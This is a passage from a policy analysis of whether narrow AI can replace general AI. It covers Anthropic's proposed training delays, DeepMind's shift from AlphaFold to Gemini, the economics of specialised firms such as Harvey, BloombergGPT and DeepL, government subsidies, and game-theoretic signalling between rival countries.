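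If he is right, a company that built only narrow AI would lose much of its influence. It would compete with rivals for fewer researchers and customers, so they would have less reason to copy it. Amodei still rejects a general halt but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

Amodei also admits that a company has more influence over safety if it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the trade-off isn't worth it, because Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even its own safety standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei accepts that the method still works for a company that isn't in front, though less powerfully. The case for leading therefore depends on whether the extra influence does more good than the extra speed does harm, and Amodei estimates neither.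 Mowshowitz doesn't sell AI models, though alarming news about AI probably brings readers to his newsletter.

### Whether six weeks is enough

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research, which is most of the work that leads to more capable systems, continues while pretraining is delayed.

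Both could be right. Six weeks might weaken Anthropic's competitive position considerably and still do little to delay dangerous AI. That would be a poor result for one-sided restraint, since the company would bear most of the burden and everyone else would gain very little extra time.

The shorter waiting period may achieve more because it applies to each new frontier model. If Anthropic kept to 14 days while AI was taking over AI research, Lifland expects that this would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and systems able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants from everyone, the delays would be about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These are medians of very wide ranges from the model built by Lifland's project, whose reputation depends partly on its forecasts of rapid progress. Even if the estimates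 are wrong, no company can provide the many years of slowdown that Lifland considers necessary just by delaying its own training runs.

### Whether a slowdown protects incumbents

Some smaller companies suspect that the leaders want a slowdown for their own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that if rules apply to laboratories that can afford many lawyers, those laboratories will write them and shut out newcomers. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to the plan, he also complained that Amodei had said nothing about how to control the officials who would enforce the rules. Le Pogam has an interest too, since start-ups generally benefit from light regulation and strong competition among their suppliers.

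His objection is most convincing for audits, risk reports and evaluators, because their cost would burden a new competitor more than Anthropic or OpenAI. It is weaker for the waiting period. As Amodei describes it, the limit covers significantly more capable models, so a company still catching up might be able to use its newest model at once while the leader waited. The objection also does not apply to a delay that one company imposes only on itself, which immediately gives its competitors more time to catch up.

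## Google DeepMind's move from specialised systems to Gemini

The companies that slowed down in 2026 all kept building general AI, so Google DeepMind's history is better evidence of whether a leader in narrow AI will stay with it. The company made its name with specialised systems for games and biology, but its main product is now Gemini, a family of general models.

### From Go to proteins

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it four years later for $650 million, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal profile of Hassabis.

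DeepMind started with games. One early system learned the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, matching the best humans after 300 games and beating them after 500. AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to propose moves and estimate who was winning, and searched likely continuations. A later system, AlphaZero, taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Each trained version played only one game, but the same method worked for all three.

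In 2018 DeepMind began work on AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory could take months or years. AlphaFold 2 compares a protein's amino acid sequence with similar sequences in other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network trained on measured structures uses these clues to predict each atom's position.

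In 2020 AlphaFold 2 easily won a blind test in which programs predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet released. Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* reports that John Moult, who co-founded the test, said at the time that AlphaFold 2 had "largely solved" structure prediction.

DeepMind first planned a service that would predict protein structures on request. Hassabis worked out during a meeting that it could predict them all instead. At ten seconds each, 200 million proteins would take one computer about 63 years, or 63 computers about one year. DeepMind released the results for free. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Biologists have used the predictions in work on a malaria vaccine and hardier crops. Biologists still struggle to predict how a protein switches between shapes, or how other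 molecules will bind to it.

### The merger with Google Brain

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red" (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Brain, its other leading AI research team. In Bloomberg, Alba and Love (2023) called the merger Google's latest move to avoid falling behind.

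In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told his staff that building more capable and general AI required moving faster and simplifying decision-making, and that the merger would combine their talent with Google's computing power. According to The Next Web, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the merged unit's first big project would be a series of multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. Google named these models Gemini.

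### Two mathematical olympiads

DeepMind tested two specialised systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and a version of Gemini in 2025. The Olympiad is a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini Deep Think |
| Form of the problems | Translated by hand into formal language | Official text |
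| Time | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Score out of 42 | 28 (silver standard) | 35 (gold standard) |

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians have written relatively few proofs in Lean, so DeepMind had little material for training. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how the company got round this:

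1. A fine-tuned Gemini model translated about a million ordinary problems into Lean.
2. AlphaProof proposed answers and searched for a series of steps that would prove or disprove them.
3. Lean checked each finished proof.
4. AlphaProof's language model trained on the proofs that passed, which prepared it for harder problems.

AlphaProof kept training during the contest on variations of the problems until it found full solutions. It solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the six, which only five students solved.

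AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry problem. A geometry proof often needs an extra point or line that isn't in the question. A language model suggests these additions, and a second program uses the rules of geometry to work out what follows. For the 2024 problem, the model suggested a point that created several pairs of similar triangles, and the system found a proof within 19 seconds. According to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, the system solved 84% of the olympiad's geometry problems from the past 25 years, up from 54% for its predecessor. Neither AlphaGeometry 2 nor AlphaProof solved the two combinatorics problems in the 2024 olympiad.

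Gemini Deep Think is a reasoning mode that explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before answering. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and the olympiad's graders marked them as they would a student's. Luong and Lockhart (2025) say in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that DeepMind gave this version extra training in theorem-proving, a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and some general hints about olympiad questions.

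The seven-point improvement is weak evidence by itself, since it comes from one extra problem in a different year's contest. A better test would give both systems the same problems and the same computing power. Neither announcement gives the computing power used, and exploring many solutions at once can use a lot of computing power in 4.5 hours. The comparison also wasn't purely between narrow and general AI, because the 2024 systems already used Gemini technology and the 2025 model had special training in mathematics.

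The gains in speed and convenience are more impressive. Gemini needed no experts to translate the problems, and it finished in hours. Two months later, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold-medal level in a university programming contest. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) says this result built directly on the olympiad work. AlphaProof could not have entered that contest, but Lean can confirm its proofs automatically, whereas somebody has to read Gemini's. DeepMind has continued to develop its formal systems.

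A country that banned general AI could probably still build something like AlphaGeometry 2. Its language model uses Gemini's design, but DeepMind trained it from scratch on artificial geometry problems. AlphaProof would be harder to build, because the country would need another way to translate a million problems into Lean.

### What stayed specialised

DeepMind kept making narrow systems. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and potential drugs. AlphaGenome predicts whether a change at one position in a person's DNA is likely to be harmful. GraphCast, a weather model that DeepMind published in 2023, learned from about four decades of past weather and can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Dotson (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model and next-generation gene prediction* that the company released a new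 gene-prediction model in November 2026.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a general model within a narrow search. A user supplies a program and an automatic way of scoring it. Gemini models suggest changes to the code, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. DeepMind also used it to speed up part of Gemini's training.

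Like the narrow systems Aguirre wants, AlphaEvolve works only on tasks with a clear score. But it depends on a model that can read and write many kinds of code, so a strict narrow-only policy would rule it out. A country with such a policy would lose some of the best tools for specialised research as well as general AI.

DeepMind's specialised approach survives most clearly at Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Google's parent, Alphabet, spun out of DeepMind in 2021. Hassabis runs the company, whose models predict how strongly a potential drug will bind to its target and whether it will also bind to other proteins, which could cause side effects. Chemists can then test a few promising compounds in the laboratory instead of thousands. The company has partnerships with Novartis and Eli Lilly, and 17 molecules in development, according to Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become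 frontier scientific researchers*.

Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports that Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. Hassabis told Fortune that the company needed more computing power, though "not the same amount of compute an AGI lab needs".

So far, investors have backed Isomorphic for its potential. Exame's *Google DeepMind desfaz equipe premiada com Nobel para reforçar aposta em IA* (2026) says that American regulators cleared the company's first compound for human trials in January. But CzechCrunch's *Vede je jeden z otců AI a z Evropy chtějí změnit* reported in October that Isomorphic had not yet tested any drug on people. Both can be true if the company has permission but hasn't started trials.

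### DeepMind in 2026

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team (summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*). DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other work, including Gemini-based projects, enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. Some had gone to Isomorphic, and nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science team, said its strategy for nine years had been to give each project a concrete goal, but that this had "evolved". DeepMind is now also building Gemini-powered systems to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work.

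Jumper himself moved to Gemini earlier in the year, joining a team trying to improve the model's coding, where Google was behind OpenAI and Anthropic. In June he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, and two AlphaFold colleagues followed him.

Randolph's account makes the break-up look less dramatic. DeepMind told her that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, and the AlphaFold database and prediction server are still available. Moult found the decision unsurprising because DeepMind had finished what it set out to do. Researchers elsewhere had also reproduced and extended much of the work.

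In August Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Pichai and Hassabis, announced that Koray Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini and that Hassabis would spend more time on Isomorphic. DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, which Google denied. In *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, Peers says he thinks the announcement changed little because Kavukcuoglu already ran the laboratory day to day.

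Computing power is harder to trace than staff. One engineer told Nolan that when something at Google underperforms, the company usually reorganises and reallocates computing power and priorities. That general description doesn't show how much computing power science teams lost to Gemini.

### Why DeepMind turned to general models

Commercial pressure explains the timing best. Google merged its laboratories within months of the code red. In an April 2026 interview transcribed by Versolexis, Hassabis agreed with the journalist Cleo Abram that ChatGPT had pulled him from science into running Google's consumer AI. Moving a Nobel laureate in chemistry to a coding team also looks like a response to competition.

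DeepMind was working on general systems before ChatGPT. In 2021 it published research on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Hassabis sums up the company's original plan as "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else." The early projects support his account. For example, DeepMind looked for a single method that could learn many Atari games instead of writing a separate program for each. In his 2026 message to staff, Hassabis said he had been working towards general AI his whole life.

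The gold-medal result came 27 months after the merger, so the technical superiority of general models can't explain the merger. DeepMind's staff moves in biology show only that the company saw more to gain elsewhere, not that Gemini predicts protein structures better than AlphaFold. Superiority helps explain why DeepMind continued the shift to general models. Once Gemini could do olympiad mathematics without translators and the same techniques also helped it write code, a separate team for each problem became harder to justify.

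According to an Economist article republished by Hindustan Times, laboratories probably invest in science mainly because hard scientific problems are the best way to improve their models. If so, specialised research also serves general AI, and even a company that seems devoted to science has a reason to keep a general model at the centre of its work.

DeepMind probably pursued general AI because that was its founding aim, and competition made it hurry. Hassabis has said that, given the choice, he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". In the Abram interview, he described an international effort like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, in which scientists would make sure they understood each step towards general AI. This might take a decade or two longer, but narrow systems would provide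 benefits in the meantime.

### Whether DeepMind could have held back

DeepMind never adopted a narrow-only policy, so its history can't show that such a policy fails. Even Hassabis's slower plan still aimed at general AI. A company that regarded AlphaFold as the goal might have behaved differently after ChatGPT. Isomorphic, which has the same founder and parent company, has stayed in drug discovery, but it never had to protect Google's search business.

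The history does show that a chief executive's preference for restraint can do little to protect it. Abram says Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google because Google promised to let it focus on scientific research. That arrangement lasted about nine years, until a rival threatened Google's main business. DeepMind also depended on Google for computing power, so it could hardly have refused to help and carried on alone.

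Google has also dropped a more explicit limit. In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, it promised not to build AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Google needed nobody's permission to end the promise. Nolan's account doesn't establish that competition caused the reversal.

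DeepMind might have lost researchers if it had stayed narrow, but the departures in 2026 are poor evidence for this because the company was already pursuing general AI. Employees attributed the departures to generous offers from rivals, the hope of getting rich by acquiring shares in those rivals before they went public, and frustration at being behind. Some scientists might have stayed longer at a laboratory that offered them another problem like protein folding.

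There is better evidence that Google's decision affected its rivals. When Gemini 3 overtook their models in late 2025, OpenAI declared a code red of its own, under roughly the same pressure that had drawn DeepMind into the race in 2022. If Google had kept DeepMind on narrow AI, OpenAI would have had one fewer reason to hurry, though it would still have been competing with Anthropic and others.

A law would have protected DeepMind better than a promise from its owner. If general AI had been illegal in the United States, Google would not have needed Gemini to defend its search business against OpenAI, because OpenAI could not have sold ChatGPT there either. The pressure would then have come from foreign companies and from Google's interest in changing the law.

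## Whether specialised AI firms survive against general models

Google paid for DeepMind's specialised research for years. An independent specialised firm has to earn revenue or raise money from investors, often while its customers could buy a general model instead. If such firms can't survive, a country that builds only narrow AI will have to support them or do without much of what they make.

### Why general models have the advantage

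A general model costs a lot to develop, but its developer can spread that cost over many markets. A developer that spent $2 billion on a model and sold it in 200 markets would have to recover an average of $10 million from each, the same as a specialised firm that spent $10 million on a model for one market. But customers in that market would be choosing between a $10 million model and a $2 billion one. The specialist has the better product only if spending $10 million on one subject improves performance in that subject more than spending $2 billion on everything. That is plausible for protein structures, since training on novels and computer code does little to help predict them. It is less plausible for contracts or financial news, where most of the job is reading well.

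General models also improve without any effort by the customer. Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, tests models on its own set of legal tasks. Its *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that general models' scores rose from about 60% in the GPT-4o generation to 90% in the GPT-5 generation. A law firm that had paid for its own model to get from 60% to 80% would have ended up behind a firm that waited for the newer general models.

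A general model can use specialised programs. If it can't predict how a protein folds, it can send the sequence to AlphaFold and explain the answer. The maker of the specialised program may still get paid, but the general model's developer deals with the customer and can switch to another supplier.

### Gwern's argument about tools and agents

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents, which act on their own, will outcompete systems that only give advice. His "tool AI" answers questions and leaves people to approve and carry out any action, a stricter definition than Tegmark's.

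1. People slow agents down. Suppose a decision takes ten seconds, five for the program and five for the person who approves it. Making the program ten times faster only cuts the total to 5.5 seconds, but removing the person as well cuts it to half a second. People may also make the results worse. In chess contests between teams of people and computers, Gwern says, the human players were increasingly the source of the mistakes by about 2007.
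2. Acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which examples to study, how long to think and what to look up learns more than one that takes whatever data it gets. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, which made it about as good as a professional, and became superhuman by playing against itself.
3. An agent can always decline to act. It can therefore do anything a tool can do, and sometimes more.

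The first premise is strongest in fast work such as share trading. In drug development, where a trial takes years, an hour of human review makes almost no difference. An AI can also do more than give advice without having complete freedom. Trading programs already act without waiting for a person, but their owners limit which trades they can make.

As for the second premise, choosing training examples is a very limited action and gives a system no power outside the computer. Language models also learned most of what they know from fixed collections of text. Gwern answers that people who make plans and act on them wrote that text, so a model that predicts it learns to imitate agents.

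The third premise holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when to do nothing. Gwern acknowledges this and adds that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power. He cites Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* for the opposing view that specialised tools will win commercially.

*Tools want to become agents* points out that if someone asks a powerful tool for the best plan, the best plan will often be one the AI carries out itself. This argument applies to a general planning system, but hardly to one that finds tumours. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI companies are building agents because their users want them.

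Even if Gwern is right, he compares tools with agents, not narrow systems with general ones. AlphaGo, for example, is a narrow agent. A country that builds only narrow AI could still use specialised agents to trade shares, fly drones or cool data centres. It would lose to rivals with general agents mainly in work that mixes many kinds of task, such as running an office.

### BloombergGPT

In *BloombergGPT*, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) described a language model with 50 billion parameters that Bloomberg, the financial data company, built for finance. They argued that general models could not replace models built for one field, and reported that theirs beat existing models on financial tasks by wide margins. *FinGPT* (2023) estimates that BloombergGPT cost $2.67 million to train, and warns that such a model goes out of date quickly because markets change.

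Within months of BloombergGPT's release, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared it with GPT-4, which had no special financial training, and with small models that other researchers had each trained for a single task. The scores are out of 100.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
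| Judging whether a financial text is positive or negative | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Answering a series of questions about company accounts | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 outscored BloombergGPT in three of the four comparisons, and its largest lead was on the task that needed several steps of reasoning. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's larger size may explain this. They took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper because they could not run the model.

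The single-task models did better than both large models at classifying headlines and finding names, but they were fragile. The method that scored 82.7 at finding names after training on similar financial agreements scored only 17.2 after training on ordinary news. These results are from 2023, and newer general models may have overtaken the small ones too.

BloombergGPT was also less specialised than its name suggests. Almost half of its training text was general, and Bloomberg wanted it to do well on general tests. It had neither GPT-4's reasoning ability nor the accuracy of a model trained for one job. Its defeat is therefore weak evidence against truly narrow systems, though it is stronger evidence against medium-sized general models presented as specialised ones. The defeat did not put Bloomberg at risk, because the company mainly sells data.

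### Harvey's switch to general models

The legal AI firm Harvey began with a custom model that it and OpenAI trained on case law (OpenAI, *Harvey*). By mid-2025, according to Sacra's *Harvey at $75M ARR* (2025), general models from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic were all beating Harvey's legal model on Harvey's own benchmark. Harvey stopped presenting itself as having a special legal model and added models from Google and Anthropic to its product. In *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design*, Grupen (2026) says that different models have different strengths and that using several makes the service more resilient.

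Giving up its own model did not hurt Harvey's sales. Sacra estimated its annual recurring revenue at $50 million in December 2024. Realtid's *AI-bolaget som tar över advokatjobben värderas till 140 miljarder*, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that the figure had passed $400 million and that the number of client organisations had grown from 1,300 to over 3,000 since March. Law360's *Legal AI Co. Harvey Raises $550M, Hitting $15.5B Valuation* reported that investors had just put in another $550 million, at a valuation Harvey gives as $15.5 billion.

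Harvey plans to spend the new money on its own legal models. The first product of this apparent return to specialised AI still depends on a general model. Tenet, released in August 2026, is a retrained version of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3. According to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, Harvey intends Tenet to replace models from OpenAI, one of Harvey's investors.

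Harvey trained Tenet on about 1,750 simulated legal assignments. In each, the model received a client's documents and a short request and wrote a piece of legal work, which another model scored against an expert's checklist. Harvey's own benchmark counts a task as complete only if the work meets every checklist item, about 50 on average. Harvey reports that Tenet completed almost twice as many unseen tasks as the original Kimi K3, a gain of nine percentage points. This implies that Tenet still completed only about one in five.

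Harvey's training used about 150 chips for two months. If the chips ran without a break, that is about 220,000 chip-hours, a third of what BloombergGPT used, though Harvey's chips were much faster. Harvey could specialise so cheaply because Moonshot had already paid to develop a model that could read, write and reason.

General progress may still matter more than legal training. According to Kimi's own website, Kimi K3 completed 26.7% of tasks in an independent version of the same benchmark before any legal training, while its predecessor had completed none. The two tests used different software and graders, so the scores aren't comparable, but the new general model seems to have brought a larger gain than Harvey's training did.

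Harvey therefore sells a narrow product without building narrow models. A strict narrow-only law would ban both Tenet and the models it is meant to replace, just as it would ban the diagnostic assistant in the earlier example.

### Data, machinery and permits

Some specialised firms have an asset that a general developer can't easily copy. Private data is the usual example, but BloombergGPT shows how easy it is to overrate. Bloomberg had been collecting financial documents for decades, yet 82% of the financial text used to train the model came from web pages and just over 1% was Bloomberg's own writing. A general developer could have found similar text elsewhere.

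Drug companies have better protection because those with laboratories can run new experiments and produce data that their competitors lack. Regulators also require human trials whichever software suggested the drug, so a better model isn't enough to win a market. This doesn't favour narrow AI as such, because a firm using a general model can run trials too. The trials also mean that specialised firms wait years for their income. Isomorphic Labs, for instance, has partners and investors but no approved drug.

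Self-driving companies need vehicles, sensors, permits and software that reacts within a fraction of a second, none of which a chatbot provides. These requirements can protect specialised firms from general models, but they are expensive to meet, and a protected firm can still run out of money. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed, closed in 2022. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian and California had suspended its permits. Competition from general models caused neither failure.

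### Translation and mathematics

DeepL, a German translation company founded in 2017, competes directly with general models, because anyone who pays for ChatGPT already has a translator. Deutschlandfunk's *DeepL kündigt weitreichenden Stellenabbau an* (2026) reports that DeepL has made no profit in recent years, although its revenue has grown. In May 2026 the company cut about 250 of its more than 1,000 jobs.

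DeepL's chief executive, Jarek Kutylowski, called the cuts a deliberate choice to reorganise around AI before the company had to. Techzine's *DeepL is laying off a quarter of its workforce* casts doubt on this explanation, since companies often give AI as an excuse for redundancies. LatestLY's *DeepL Layoffs* (2026) points to intense competition from ChatGPT. Either explanation could be true, and a company that loses money has reason to cut costs anyway.

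DeepL has responded by investing further in translation while also expanding beyond it. It hired the team from Mixhalo, an audio streaming company, to work on live speech translation, according to The Decoder's *AI translation company DeepL cuts around 250 jobs*. It still builds its own models and announced a new one for translation, Aure v2, on 26 November (DeepL, 2026). But a year earlier it had launched an agent that handles customer service and sales records, which is hard to call narrow. If DeepL needs general products to survive, its survival is weak evidence that an industry limited to narrow AI could do the same.

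Companies that work on formal mathematics have attracted more money in less time. Harmonic says it is aiming for "mathematical superintelligence" rather than general AI, according to The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025). Its model, Aristotle, reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 olympiad problems, as did general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Unlike them, Aristotle wrote its proofs in Lean, the language AlphaProof had used. *Harmonic Raises $120 Million Series C* (2025) put the company's value at $1.45 billion. Axiom Math, then a year old with about 20 employees, raised $200 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6 billion, according to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). These sums reflect investors' hopes rather than revenue from customers.

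General developers have entered this field too. In October 2026, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, and Exame's *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026) reports that some came with Lean proofs. So far, general models have created work for Axiom. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes how Axiom's agents translated the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work, into about 16 million lines of checked code, which mathematicians can use to test new results. Inc. Russia reports that Axiom also took a result that a mathematician said he had obtained with Claude and extended it within nine days, though nobody has fully reviewed either of the two papers Axiom published.

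Harmonic and Axiom now want to check computer code as well, because general models write so much of it and make mistakes. Their best market therefore depends on general AI. If their own country banned it, they would have to sell to foreign users of general models or check code that people had written. Axiom's system learned from mathematical proofs and then scored well at verifying code, which is good for business but suggests the system is less narrow than it looks.

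Lanyon AI (2026), a newer start-up with $10.6 million from investors, uses a language model to propose a specification. Conventional software then produces code and a proof together from that specification. The company claims that its own product needs only a tiny fraction of the computing power of leading general models, but it has an interest in saying so. A strict narrow-AI law also might not allow the language model.

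### What the surviving firms have in common

The table gives a rough judgement of how each company would fare if its own country adopted a strict narrow-only law.

| Company | What it sells | Models it uses | Likely effect of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | Financial data and news | Various, including a half-general one of its own | Could keep selling data and use single-task models |
| Harvey | Legal software | General models, some retrained | Would lose the basis of its product |
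| DeepL | Translation and office agents | Its own translation models | Could keep translation but probably not the agents |
| Harmonic and Axiom | Checked proofs and code | Their own mathematical models | Might stay legal but would lose customers at home |

None of these companies relies only on having a better language model. Bloomberg has its data, and Harvey has engineers who work alongside its clients' lawyers. Harmonic and Axiom sell proofs that a computer can check, which are most valuable where mistakes have serious consequences. DeepL has the least protection and is the one that has had to cut a quarter of its staff. But Harvey grew fastest, and did so by giving up its own model.

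This comparison leaves out firms that failed, which could make any shared trait look important. Suppose 40 of 100 new specialised firms sell results that a computer can check. If a quarter of each type survive, 10 survivors will sell checkable results and 15 won't. Someone who studied only the survivors might conclude that checkable results were a common route to success, although they made no difference.

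Failed start-ups often close quietly or are bought for their staff, while companies that raise money announce it, so the public record probably makes specialised firms look healthier than they are. A small, profitable firm that sells tumour-detection software has little reason to seek publicity, which biases the record somewhat in the other direction. Nobody can say what share of specialised firms survives without a count of all those that started in a given year.

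### How a government could support narrow AI

Even if a ban on general AI removed their main competitors at home, specialised firms would still need customers who could pay enough to fund development. A government could help in several ways.

A government could promise to buy a product before anyone builds it. Suppose a medical system costs $30 million to develop and hospitals would pay $4 million a year for it over five years. The firm would lose $10 million, so nobody would invest. If the government promised another $3 million a year for a system that passed an agreed test, revenue would total $35 million and the project would be worthwhile, leaving aside interest and running costs.

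Such contracts have to specify which models a supplier may use, because a buyer that asks only for a good legal product will usually end up supporting general AI. For example, the Swedish Bar Association signed framework agreements with four legal AI suppliers in February 2026, after checking their quality. In August, one of them, Legora, became a launch partner for Google's Gemini product for lawyers.

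Liability rules could help narrow systems compete with general ones where the narrow systems are safer. If a general system has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of damage, and a specialised one has a 0.1% chance, their expected damages are $1 million and $100,000 a year. If the supplier had to pay for all the damage, the specialised system could cost up to $900,000 more to run each year and still be the cheaper choice. The government would have to require insurance, since a small firm could otherwise go bankrupt and leave the victims unpaid. But liability would do little for a company like DeepL, because most translation mistakes cause too little harm to affect the price.

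A government could also pay for measurements that specialised systems need, such as protein structures or medical scans, and share them with domestic firms. This would probably help most in science, where lack of data is often the main obstacle, and least in law and office work, where general models are ahead for reasons other than data.

The cost of keeping specialised AI firms in business depends on whether general AI stays legal at home. If it does, the firms need larger subsidies with each new general model. Gwern accepts that regulation could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the commercial pressure to remain. If the country bans general AI, its specialised firms need less public money, but its hospitals, courts and businesses may pay more for worse services. The ban would not protect exports, because foreign customers could still buy general models.

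## Whether success with specialised systems persuades rivals

Suppose a country has banned general AI and kept its specialised firms in business, and now has better medicines and cheaper electricity to show for it. A rival might look at these results and decide to copy the policy. To bring that about, the country would have to convince the rival of three things:

- Specialised systems deliver large gains.
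- General AI would add too little to those gains to justify its dangers.
- The country could have built general AI and chose not to.

The last condition matters because a country with no chance of building general AI loses nothing by banning it, so a rival learns nothing from the ban. Meeting all three conditions may still not persuade rivals. After 1977 the United States could make much the same case against plutonium reprocessing, but France, Britain and Japan continued reprocessing.

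### Why a rival might believe a costly example

A country that wants its rivals to stop has a motive to exaggerate. Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, asked how a leader with the same motive can win over rational followers who know about it and are free to ignore the leader. In his model, only the leader knows how worthwhile a task is, and convinces the followers by working hard at it first, where they can see.

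UBS Center's *The Economics of Leadership* gives a simple version. A boss and a worker each decide whether to work over the weekend. The work is equally likely to have high, moderate or low value, and only the boss knows which. Each of them gets the following payoffs:

| Value of the work | Both work | Works alone | Relaxes while the other works | Both relax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 300 | 150 | 250 | 100 |
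| Moderate | 150 | 75 | 175 | 100 |
| Low | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

When the work has moderate value, the boss would like to tell the worker that it is very valuable and then go skiing, which gives the boss 175. The worker therefore has no reason to trust what the boss says. Seeing the boss at the office is more convincing, because if the work had low value, the boss would get 0 by working and 100 by relaxing. The worker can then rule out low value. High and moderate value remain equally likely, so the worker expects 225 from working and 212.5 from relaxing.

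In the AI version, restraint, meaning building only narrow AI, takes the place of working. In the high row, restraint is each country's best choice whatever the other does, as Tegmark believes. The moderate row is a prisoner's dilemma, and in the low row restraint is a waste. If American laboratories knew which row applied and Chinese ones didn't, China would learn from an American withdrawal from general AI that restraint was not a waste, and might follow.

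A small doubt is enough to stop the worker from following. Relaxing becomes the better choice if the worker thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the boss had nowhere else to go and would have come in anyway. A rival would likewise ignore a country's ban on general AI if it thought there was more than a 25% chance that the country couldn't build it. In a race, the leader's exit also makes it easier for the follower to win, and the follower would carry on if that raised its payoff from doing so by more than 12.5 points. These thresholds depend on invented payoffs, but the leader's exit would make carrying on more attractive in any race where winning matters.

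Hermalin's model also applies only when followers can't judge the matter for themselves. In a laboratory test that UBS Center describes, workers who didn't know the value of the work followed the boss 81% of the time, while those who knew it followed only a third of the time. China would be closer to the informed workers, because its scientists can read about the results of specialised systems in journals and its companies can test their own general models. American companies probably know more about the dangers, because they work with their strongest models before anyone else sees them. China would therefore learn more from an American withdrawal about the dangers of general AI than about the value of narrow AI.

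If the high row is true, the United States can publish its evidence, because China would have its own reasons to stop. But if the moderate row is true, publishing the evidence would show China that it could gain by continuing, and the American example would no longer be persuasive.

Followers may also have motives that Hermalin left out. In *Leadership in Teams*, an experiment on his model, leading by example worked more through reciprocity than through information. Followers seem to have worked harder in return for the leader's effort. If examples work that way, their effect depends heavily on relations between the countries, and a government that regards the other as an enemy may not want to reciprocate.

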